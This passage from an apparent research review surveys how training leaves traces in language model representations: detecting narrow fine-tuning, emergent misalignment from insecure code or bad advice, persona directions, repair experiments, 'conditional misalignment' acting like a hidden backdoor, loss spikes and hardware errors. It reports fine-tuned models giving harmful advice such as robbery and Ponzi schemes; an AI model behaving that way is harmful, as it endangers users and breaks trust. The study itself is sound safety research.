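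| What the agent received | Questions it could ask | Found the broad subject | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent did about as well when the comparison was with the base model from before post-training, even though the difference then included ordinary chat training as well as the narrow subject. Chat training by itself left little or no readable trace, so the effect seems to depend on how narrow the data is.

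### A common shift and its cause

An average difference doesn't show whether the geometry has been deformed. Moving every activation by exactly $\bar\delta$ would leave the distances between them unchanged, as when all four seasons shifted together. The shift could still affect the outputs, for instance by making "cake" slightly more likely everywhere.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. When every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking words more likely all the time. To test this, they replaced the tuned model's activations along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's and left every other direction alone:

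$$\tilde h = h^{\text{tuned}}-\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^{T}}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}\big(h^{\text{tuned}}-h^{\text{original}}\big)$$

This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if they had overfit, but raised it slightly in Gemma 3 1B. Swapping activations along unrelated directions also disrupted Gemma more than the other two, which suggests that fine-tuning had changed its representations in other ways too.

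Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removes the trace. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 web documents. Adding 4,000 weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. Presumably, a constant shift towards baking words worsens the model's predictions on text about other things, so training discourages it. However, the models sometimes learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so part of the trace may have disappeared because the models had learned less.

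*Diff Mining* (2026), which compares two models' logits instead of their activations, still finds traces in the mixed models. It found more words related to the fine-tuning subject at every mixing ratio tested. Chat data seems to hide the trace less well than web text. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), mixing in chat data only partly hid the trace, and in models trained on false facts about baking, the added chat data made the activation differences look less natural.

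These experiments don't show how long the trace lasts, because the models weren't trained further after the narrow fine-tuning. The mixing results can't substitute for tests of later training, because later training weakened backdoors much more than mixing did.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They call this effect, which they first reported in 2025, emergent misalignment.

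Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the reported rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found that 20% of responses to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of responses to a wider set of 48. In their control experiment, where the requests presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

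*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects had the same effect as training on insecure code. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o responded to a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

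Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained models on harmful answers for one combination of subject and task, such as medical tutoring, and tested them on the others. Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in a new subject than to a new task in the same subject. Overlapping activations might explain this pattern, since Lu and colleagues had found that a model's raw vectors cluster by type of prompt, but the fine-tuning experiment doesn't establish that.

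### Strengthening a direction that already exists

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for the internal cause of the misalignment. They trained it on the base version of GPT-4o, so its features could not have come from the harmful fine-tuning. From its 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activation rose most on a set of test questions, added each one's direction to the original model, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

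The strongest feature normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona". Adding its direction $v$ to the original model's activations produced harmful answers, and subtracting it from the tuned models' activations suppressed them. In its simplest form, the geometric account is therefore

$$h^{\text{tuned}}(x)\approx h^{\text{original}}(x)+s\,v$$

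where $v$ is a direction the model already had and fine-tuning increases its strength $s$. This is like Kumar's equation for a backdoor, except that the shift doesn't wait for a trigger.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests why training would strengthen this direction. When they added it to the original model without changing any weights, the loss fell on every set of bad advice and rose on almost every set of good advice. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice is apparently an easy way to predict bad advice, and it also strengthens the character's other habits.

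The internal change can appear before the behaviour changes, so testing only behaviour can miss it. With only 5% bad examples in the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Harmful answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

A single strengthened direction explains only part of emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens features associated with clear, practical answers. Restoring the most weakened feature brought misalignment below 1% in all the tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examined four open models and found that most of the features with the largest changes had no obvious connection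 to alignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) acknowledges that a direction obtained by subtracting the activations for good answers from those for bad answers may also include differences in content or style.

### Removing the direction during training

Nadaf avoided that problem by running identical answers through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The difference in activations then reflected who was supposed to be speaking. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, which span a small subspace.

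If the columns of $U$ and $V$ hold perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

$$\tfrac14\lVert U^{T}V\rVert^2$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 4/5,120, or about 0.0008, for random ones in this model's 5,120 dimensions. The average overlap between subjects was 0.51, which means that much of the distinction between reckless and careful speakers was the same whether they were discussing code or sports. This shared structure existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

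Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations, and compared the result with several controls.

| What Nadaf removed | When | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace | Throughout training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size | Throughout training | 27.5% |
| Persona subspace without its overlap with the assistant direction | Throughout training | 0.0% |
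| Persona subspace | Only while generating answers, after training | About a third fewer |

The random control shows that removing an arbitrary subspace of this size isn't enough. But a random subspace probably carries much less of the model's activity, and Nadaf did not run a control that matched for this. The persona subspace also overlaps with the assistant direction, which represents the model's usual helpful character (their cosine averaged 0.565). Removing the subspace might therefore have worked by disrupting that character, but the result was the same after Nadaf removed the overlap.

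Conversely, adding the persona subspace to the original model produced more misaligned answers as the strength increased, up to 45.4%. Adding a random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers.

These results are good evidence that the subspace can cause misalignment, but weaker evidence about what removing it does. With the subspace removed, the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give, and its score on that task fell from 0.90 to 0. The model may have lost the ability to play any bad character, which would prevent misalignment without showing that misalignment has its own mechanism. All the measurements also come from one model.

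The change was much harder to locate in the weights. In three published misaligned models, only 0.3% of the weight change lay along the persona directions, and subtracting that part didn't reduce misalignment. Nadaf also stopped the weights that write to the residual stream from changing along the subspace, and misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Activations can move a long way in one direction without the weights changing much along it, because changes elsewhere can make existing weights produce a stronger signal.

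### Misalignment that returns by another route

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried a softer restriction. They found 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and suppress misalignment, and penalised fine-tuning for pushing them in the harmful direction. For the features that misalignment strengthens, with activations $z_k$, the training loss was

$$L = L_{\text{fine-tuning}}+\lambda\,\Big\langle\sum_k \max\big(0,\;z_k^{\text{tuned}}-z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2\Big\rangle$$

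where the angle brackets mean an average over tokens and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For features that misalignment weakens, the penalty applied to decreases.

After one pass through the data, a suitable penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects. Unlike Nadaf's model, these models mostly still gave the narrow bad advice, and incoherent answers rose by only 2.7 percentage points. But with more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

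Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested where the returning misalignment had come from. It still returned when they froze all the layers after the penalised one, so changes to those layers weren't necessary. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as it generated each token eliminated the misalignment. They then searched that layer again and found other features that could cause misalignment, and penalising both sets kept the rate lower. The model had most likely learned to use other directions that had much the same effect.

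Any test based on a single direction could miss a trace of fine-tuning. For example, researchers could find the toxic persona feature back at its original level and wrongly conclude that no trace remained. Removing a whole subspace may be harder to get around than penalising selected features, since Nadaf reports that misalignment did not return during a second pass.

### How many good examples repair a model

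Misaligned models seem easy to repair. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 secure examples brought misalignment almost to zero. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although health is unrelated to insecure code. Askin and colleagues found similar results in smaller open models. Fine-tuning on good answers from almost any combination of subject and task reduced misalignment to near zero.

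*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about apparent lasting effects of fine-tuning. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment dropped within 40 safe examples and stayed low during the second round of risky advice, as if the model had become resistant to it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again.

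They conclude that response length largely explained the apparently instant repair. But the result they describe most clearly is the loss of the immunity, and Nadaf interprets it that way too. Length could plausibly affect both, because 40 long answers contain more tokens to learn from than 40 short ones. Other repair experiments used different data, so this doesn't show that length explains their results. Still, counts such as "120 examples" would be more informative if reported with the number of tokens.

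Rao and colleagues also found no reliable internal sign of misalignment. Earlier work had reported a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes as misalignment appeared. They saw one such turn in the first round, but it did not coincide with the change in behaviour, and later rounds produced many irregular turns. This result is compatible with the evidence for persona directions, because they tracked weights and that evidence comes mainly from activations. Nadaf's measurements also suggest that the weights would be a poor place to look for persona directions.

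The behavioural effect varies between models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on the original insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.5–8.0% when the code was presented as teaching material, so the control that had largely removed the effect in GPT-4o failed here. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models and 13 datasets and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. It also warns that a loss of ability can register as misalignment on the usual tests. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of the effect, though the effect has appeared in too many experiments to dismiss.

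### What remains after repair

Wang and colleagues measured internal features after using good examples to repair misaligned models. As the insecure-code model became less misaligned, the features that had driven the misalignment also became less active. But when the good examples were health advice, the toxic persona feature did not return to its original level, even though only 0.5% of the answers were still misaligned. This is direct evidence that a trace remained in the representations after most of the misaligned behaviour was gone.

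The evidence is limited to a short repair of one model, and some of the remaining activation could come from the health advice itself. A better comparison would be with a copy of the model trained on the same health advice but never on insecure code. The behaviour was not fully repaired either. The model repaired with health advice wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and some of the broader misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal levels after 180 steps.

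*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers can make a broadly misaligned model pass the standard tests while leaving something like a backdoor. When the prompt contained certain cues, the repaired models were as broadly misaligned as those that had not received this later training.

Even exactly reversing the training preferences doesn't restore the model's earlier state. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) alternated harmful and corrective training on Llama 3.1, using the same dataset with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The effect of the same data depended on the model's earlier training. Over several rounds, the model ended up less unsafe after harmful training than it had in the first round, and more unsafe after corrective training, until both levels stabilized.

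## Loss spikes and hardware errors during training

Training can also go wrong on ordinary text if the optimizer takes overly large steps or a chip miscalculates. These failures can disturb every weight at once, so they might seem more likely than a single odd document to distort a model's representations.

### How an optimizer can cause a spike

The Adam optimizer can cause a loss spike, a jump in the loss that usually subsides, without any help from the data. It keeps two running averages for each weight. If $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$, they are

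$$m_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

and the weight moves by $-\eta\,m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, leaving aside weight decay and some small corrections. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives larger steps to weights whose recent gradients were small. With the common default $\beta_2=0.999$, $v_t$ mostly reflects the last thousand or so steps, so it reacts slowly.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace spikes to this slowness. Under plain gradient descent, a weight overshoots further at every step once the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$. For Adam, they derive the stability condition

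$$\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{1-\beta_1}{1+\beta_1}\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{v_t}}\right)H_t\right)<\frac{2}{\eta}$$

Here $H_t$ is the matrix of curvatures, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature after Adam's rescaling, which has to stay below two divided by the learning rate. When training goes well, gradients shrink and $v_t$ shrinks with them, so the rescaled curvature can grow past this limit even if the loss surface itself never gets sharper.

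The simplest test has one weight and the loss $\tfrac12\theta^2$, whose curvature is always 1. With $\beta_1=0.9$, training is stable only while $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}<38$, and the loss spiked when this ratio reached about 38, whatever the learning rate. In one run with $\beta_2=0.99$, this happened at step 782. The gradients then began to grow, but older and larger gradients still dominated $v_t$, which kept shrinking until step 845. By then $\sqrt{v_t}$ had fallen by another 27%, which made the instability worse. When Bai and colleagues used $\beta_1=0.6$ and $\beta_2=0.5$, $v_t$ responded immediately and the loss only wobbled.

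The same account fits small language models fairly well. In a transformer with about 10 million parameters, the rescaled curvature along the gradient exceeded the limit for three consecutive steps at each of seven spikes and at no other time. In a model with 187 million parameters, lowering $\beta_2$ reduced the number of spikes. But the proofs cover only the one-weight case, and Bai and colleagues expect the shape of the loss surface to contribute to spikes in large models.

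So a spike isn't good evidence that the model has just been trained on unusual data. Unusual examples can contribute, as in the opposing groups of outliers described earlier, but removing them may not help for long. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) skipped the batches that set off fast spikes and restored the optimizer's earlier state, but this only postponed the next spike.

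Chen and colleagues also describe a slower failure caused by rounding. Adam's rescaling can make all the output vectors drift in the same direction, which adds the same number to every logit. The distances between the output vectors stay the same, and in exact arithmetic so do the probabilities. But many developers compute in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which numbers between 256 and 512 are spaced 2 apart. Logits of 300 and 301 both become 300, so two tokens become equally likely when one should be 2.7 times as likely as the other. Some of their runs looked healthy for most of training, then deteriorated and never recovered. Computing the output layer in 32-bit format prevented this over the training lengths they tested.

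### Which spikes do damage

Bai and colleagues sorted loss spikes into four kinds by studying a small transformer that learned to find marked items in sequences. They trained it on 1,800 examples and tested it on 200.

| Kind of spike | Before the spike | After the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Training and test loss both falling | Both resume falling |
| Benign | Training loss very low, test loss high | Test loss falls quickly |
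| Malignant | Both low | Training loss keeps falling, test loss stops improving |
| Catastrophic | Both low | Neither recovers |

All four kinds crossed the same stability limit, so the mechanism doesn't determine the outcome. The benign kind may also be uncommon in pretraining. It helps a model that has overfitted a small dataset, whereas a language model trains on most of its text only once or a few times.

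Developers of large models pay more attention to how long a spike lasts. The Ling team at Ant Group reports in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) that narrow, sharp spikes tend to do little harm, while wide ones can damage stability and performance. When a wide spike first occurs, the team's software skips the update, saves the data and retries the step. If the spike returns, the software lowers the learning rate for that step. The distinction is a rule of thumb about performance, so a narrow spike could still have changed the model in ways the benchmarks missed.

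### Spikes that never reach the released model

Another response is to go back to a saved checkpoint and train again from there. The weights from the abandoned stretch are then gone, and any trace the spike left in them is gone too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models describes six open models, shows how often this happens. The team compared the loss $y_t$ at each step with its recent median $m_t$:

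$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{s_t}$$

where $s_t$ measures the usual size of fluctuations. A spike began when $z_t$ rose above 5 and ended once it had stayed below 2 for three steps.

| Model (parameters) | Spikes on the path that was kept | Spikes on discarded branches | Discarded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 65 | 2 | 3% |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 21% |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 5% |
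| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 9% |
| 375 billion, first phase | 83 | 184 | 69% |
| 375 billion, second phase | 71 | 38 | 35% |

The discarded shares for the largest model probably overstate how many separate problems the team avoided, because each failed replay of the same steps adds to the total. Near step 200,520 of the first phase, the run restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times. Still, 154 spikes remained on the path that led to the released model. Most were brief, and half of those in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer. All six models used $\beta_2=0.95$, so a faster running average evidently doesn't prevent all spikes.

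The restarts also suggest that spikes depend on the model's state as well as the batch. The loss once jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. When the team resumed from a checkpoint a few dozen steps earlier, the loss spiked again at nearly the same place in five of the six attempts that got that far. Going back about 3,500 steps solved the problem, at least for a few hundred steps. If the replays used the same batches, the batches alone can't have caused the spike.

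Some of these restarts are nearly twin runs. On one branch, which the team later discarded, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team resumed from about 2,100 steps before the spike, and the replay passed the same point without spiking. If checkpoints from the discarded branch still exist, comparing the two branches' activations would show how a wide spike affects the geometry. The team reports only losses and gradient sizes for this episode.

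### When a chip returns a wrong number

Some hardware faults produce wrong results without any error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Google estimated that it happened every week or two while Gemini was training, and Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to it. Memory chips have codes that catch many storage errors, but those codes don't check whether a multiplication was right.

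Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same model on a faulty machine and a healthy one, using software that fixed the order of every operation. This made healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

In a test of individual computations, the worst machine got about 2.9% of the values in the forward attention calculation wrong, while some others made no errors. A few values were wrong by factors of hundreds or more. But when Ma and colleagues reset the weights after every step to stop errors from accumulating, the error in the gradient was never more than 5.1% of the gradient's length.

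Ma and colleagues then let the errors accumulate during pretraining. The loss stayed nearly identical to the healthy machine's, while the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's weights. On one machine, nothing differed for the first 450 steps, and then the weights began to diverge quickly. The weights drifted at about the same speed on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and the loss surface then determines how quickly the paths separate. This fits the earlier finding that changing a single weight can make two runs diverge.

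To see whether the faulty machines changed the model's outputs, they fine-tuned Mistral 7B on multiple-choice questions. On a set about everyday situations, changing the random seed for the data order changed 6.7% of the answers. Training on one of the faulty machines changed 6.2%, and in general the faulty machines changed no more answers than the new seed did. The comparison is less informative for mathematics questions, where the new seed changed 57% of the answers and the models were right only about 37% of the time.

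Three of the machines produced loss spikes during fine-tuning on everyday situations. The models on two of them recovered and ended with about 90% accuracy, like the model on the healthy machine, and their answers differed from that model's by 5.0% and 5.6%. On the third machine, a spike came near the end of training and accuracy fell to zero. This suggests that a model can recover from a large disturbance if enough training remains. However, the machines were still faulty during the recovery, so the experiment doesn't measure whether the effects last after the errors stop.

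### Which errors fade

Real faults occur unpredictably, so other researchers inject errors at chosen places. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications. Only flips in the bits that set a number's order of magnitude measurably changed the loss. Errors in the forward pass, which computes the predictions, caused at most small spikes that disappeared immediately. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradients, did more harm because they fed directly into the weight updates.

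An error in the backward pass that lasted one step, halfway through a 1,000-step run, had no clear effect on the final loss. One that lasted nine steps raised it from 4.30 to 4.35. In longer runs with an error about every 100 steps, each error set training back by roughly 30 to 40 steps. That delay was lasting, but it doesn't imply that anything unusual remained inside the model. Detecting suspicious updates and recomputing those steps brought the loss back to normal.

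A corrupted gradient can also have a lasting effect on the optimizer. To guard against this, developers usually clip the gradient, which means limiting its overall length. In one case without clipping, an enormous gradient made Adam's $v_t$ infinite. Every later update to the affected weights was then divided by infinity, and training stalled. Restoring only the weights wouldn't fix this, but discarding the optimizer's averages would. The K2 team discarded them for other reasons between the two phases of training its largest model.

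Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, compared errors in different parts of a layer. They corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time, in 1% of the training steps, in two models with 124 and 135 million parameters. In attention, the model compares a token's query vector with earlier tokens' key vectors to determine how much of each earlier token's value vector to use. Errors in the values, the attention output or the feedforward part made the loss jump, but the effect mostly faded. Errors in the queries and keys hardly changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end of training.

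This is probably because attention converts the query-key comparisons into attention weights that add up to 1. A very wrong query therefore produces an output of normal size that draws on the wrong tokens, and the resulting updates disrupt training. A wrong value enters the residual stream at full size, which makes it easier to notice. Errors in the gradients had similarly large effects almost wherever they occurred.

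Altenbernd and colleagues had found forward errors mostly harmless, including those in the attention comparisons. Their result may differ because they disturbed a small part of the chip's calculations. "Lasting" also has a narrow meaning in the work by Xia and colleagues. They trained the 135-million-parameter model for about 800 steps, with errors scattered throughout, and compared its final loss with that of repeated clean runs, which vary less than runs with new seeds.

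### Different weights are not yet a deformed representation

None of these studies compared how a damaged model and its twin arrange the same inputs after the errors or spikes are over. Ma and colleagues say they want to understand how the learned representations differ, but they measured losses, weights and answers. Altenbernd and colleagues tracked the scores inside attention as a warning sign. Xia and colleagues came closest by measuring how far an injected error changed the activations in later parts of the network. That change comes from the wrong number passing through the network, so it doesn't show what the activations are like once the chip computes correctly again.

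Measuring weight drift can't replace this comparison, because weights can change without affecting the representations or the outputs, as the small network in the first section showed. Behaviour can also change noticeably when the weights drift only slightly. Xia and colleagues corrupted ten numbers at a time, 813 times, in a model with 1 billion parameters. The final weights differed from the clean run's by only 0.69%, but the two models' most likely next tokens differed 5.8% of the time.

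Judging by the answers of models trained on the faulty machines, hardware errors seem unlikely in most cases to change a model's representations more than a different seed would, though models can give the same answers and still differ internally. Ma and colleagues' pairs of models would be well suited to a direct test. A researcher could move the damaged model to a healthy machine, continue training both models on the same data, and compare their activations with those of a run from another seed.

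## What later fine-tuning overwrites and what it leaves

Most people use only fine-tuned models, so an effect of pretraining reaches them only if it remains after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can stop a behaviour within a few steps, but the activations that supported it may change little.

### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, argued that this is what usually happens. In one experiment, they trained small transformers to count letters in a string, almost always a's. They then fine-tuned the models to count b's. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could keep counting a's and add one.

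When Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models that counted a's to count b's instead, using a low learning rate, the models apparently kept the old ability and learned a small "wrapper" around it. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from their activations. After the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the models went back to counting a's and got worse at counting b's. At a learning rate ten times higher, probes recovered the number of a's less accurately, so the wrapper account fits fine-tuning at low learning rates best.

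Jain and colleagues also retrained the models on the old task. If pretraining had included plenty of questions about b's, the models recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut case, where the wrapper was clearest, recovery still took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had learned to count b's but not a's.

A more realistic test used models that write simple stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned a model to avoid plot twists and then taught it to write them again. For comparison, they taught twists to a model whose pretraining stories had contained none. In one version of the experiment, both models started with twists in 12% of their stories:

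| Steps of training on twists | Model that had unlearned twists | Model that had never learned them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The old ability gave a clear head start that had disappeared by 3,000 steps. Nearly all the reported percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so the story samples were probably small.

### Deleting half of a grammar

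*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (November 2026) tracked behaviour and representations separately over up to 10 million fine-tuning steps. It used an artificial grammar, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had to represent.

Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. The grammar replaces the symbol with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, for four rounds in total, which gives 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol has six possible pairs at each level, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so the tokens determine every symbol above them. The grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sequences, or about 11 trillion.

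The researchers trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters on 128 million of these sequences. They then deleted three of the six rules for every symbol and fine-tuned the model on sequences that used only the other three. The fine-tuning data contained no new rules, and the loss did not specifically penalize the deleted ones.

The researchers measured behaviour by letting the model write its own sequences and counting how often it used a deleted rule. The share fell from one half to near zero at every level of the grammar. The model stopped using rules near the tokens first, and each level further up took about 1.7 times as long as the one below. The researchers link this to the size of the initial gradient, which depends on how much the deletion changes the next-token probabilities. A higher rule affects a given token less directly, so deleting it produces a smaller gradient. That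 argument strictly covers only the lowest level, and why the pattern continues further up remains an open problem.

To measure representations, they took a sequence $x$ and replaced one of its pairs with a deleted synonym to get $x'$. They then compared the model's final vectors just before the last token:

$$q^R=\frac{1}{d}\big\langle \hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\big\rangle$$

Here $\hat h$ is the vector after rescaling each of its $d$ numbers to a standard spread, and the angle brackets denote an average over many sequences. A score near 1 means the model still treats the deleted pair as a synonym. Replacing the symbol with a different one gives a lower reference score.

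The score stayed near 1 after the deleted rules had disappeared from the model's output, and it took orders of magnitude more steps to begin falling towards the reference. During that time, the model could still correctly continue a context written in deleted rules, using permitted ones.

### Steady pushes and random drift

The researchers' explanation starts from how Adam moves weights. Because it rescales gradients, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the weight travels a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the direction varies randomly from batch to batch, many of the steps cancel. The average squared distance then grows by $\eta^2$ per step, so the typical distance after $t$ steps is $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To travel a distance $r$ therefore takes

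$$t_{\text{steady}}=\frac{r}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{noise}}=\left(\frac{r}{\eta}\right)^2$$

For a distance of 0.01, the formulas give these numbers of steps:

| Learning rate | Steady gradient | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.000033 | 300 | 90,000 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Cutting the learning rate $\eta$ to a third makes a steady change take three times as many steps $t$, and a change from accumulated random noise nine times as many. The researchers fine-tuned the model at three learning rates, each about a third of the one before. The behaviour curves coincided when plotted against $\eta t$, and the representation curves when plotted against $\eta^2 t$. This is good evidence that a steady gradient suppresses the deleted rules and that accumulated noise later wears away their representations.

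Ordinary training keeps lowering the probability of deleted continuations after the model has stopped producing them, but this did not cause the eventual damage to the representations. The researchers changed the loss to ignore any wrong token whose logit was more than 8 below the highest (about 3,000 times less likely than the top token). The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representation score fell on the same schedule as before.

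Two ways of constraining the weights had opposite effects. One was weight decay, and the other was a similar pull towards the weights' values before fine-tuning, $\theta_0$, instead of towards zero:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\eta\lambda\,(\theta_0-\theta)$$

Either pull acts over about $1/(\eta\lambda)$ steps, which is 100,000 at a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.0001 and a strength $\lambda$ of 0.1. When this was shorter than the time random drift needed to erase the representations, weight decay made them fade sooner. The pull towards the old weights delayed the loss, and when it was strong enough, a probe could still identify the symbols behind deleted rules at the end of the run. Neither pull changed how quickly the model stopped using the rules, so the behaviour could change without the representations being lost. Post-training without weight decay, as in the OLMo 2 study, should therefore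 preserve more of the representations formed in pretraining.

The researchers also retrained fine-tuned models on the full grammar. When retraining started after the behaviour had changed but before the representations were lost, the models relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than the same network could learn them from scratch. But relearning began to slow while the probe was still nearly perfect, because further fine-tuning had made the deleted rules increasingly improbable. Slow relearning alone is therefore weak evidence that a representation is gone. This test used only one random seed.

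### Removing French from a bilingual model

To see whether natural language behaves the same way, the researchers trained a model with about 34 million parameters on documents whose sentences switched randomly between English and French. They then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing in French long before step 100 of fine-tuning.

After about 100 steps, the model's vectors for coherent French sentences began to resemble its vectors for the same sentences with their words shuffled, which indicated that representations were being lost. Until then, a French context had helped the model predict an English sentence as much as an English context did. By the end of fine-tuning, the French context barely helped.

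Relearning slowed at about the same point. After 100 steps of English-only training, the model recovered its French almost immediately when bilingual training resumed. After 1,000 steps, it needed nearly as much training to relearn French as a model that had seen only English needed to learn it. Experiments with English and Turkish gave similar results.

"Slow" is relative here, since a hundred steps covered about 3.3 million tokens, a thousandth of the model's pretraining. The paper describes this model's fine-tuning at only one learning rate, so the later loss could come from random drift, as in the grammar, or from a steady gradient that favours English.

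The evidence from existing models is weaker. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on Python code with a single style of indentation or string formatting. They found a similar gap between behaviour and representations only "in limited cases".

### When a model misreads what it represents

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. One task was to judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. The score, $d'$, is 0 at chance and negative when a model tends to rank human texts as more AI-like than AI texts.

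Probes separated the texts well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance, and post-training lowered their $d'$ by 0.34 on average. The relevant information was therefore still in the activations when the models answered badly. But classifiers that only counted words did about as well as the probes, so the probe results don't show that the models recognised AI writing as such.

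Laubrock then tested whether probes trained on a base model worked on its post-trained version, and vice versa. For activations at the text itself, switching models lowered $d'$ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the position where the answer forms, it lowered $d'$ by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. Many of the probes at the text had the highest possible score, which would hide a small drop. In the two Gemma 3 models, CKA showed noticeable changes in the activations at the text, although the probes still transferred well.

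A natural guess is that post-training had changed only the last layers. To check, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of the other. For Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, the results on textbook summaries were:

| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | $d'$ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Base | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
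| Fine-tuned | Base | −0.50 |

The lower layers determined the outcome. The last combination did worse than either original model, so joining the two had some effect of its own. Halfway up the network, swapping the activations at the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred the whole difference. Swapping only the activations at the text changed nothing at that depth, although in the lower half of Apertus they also carried part of the difference.

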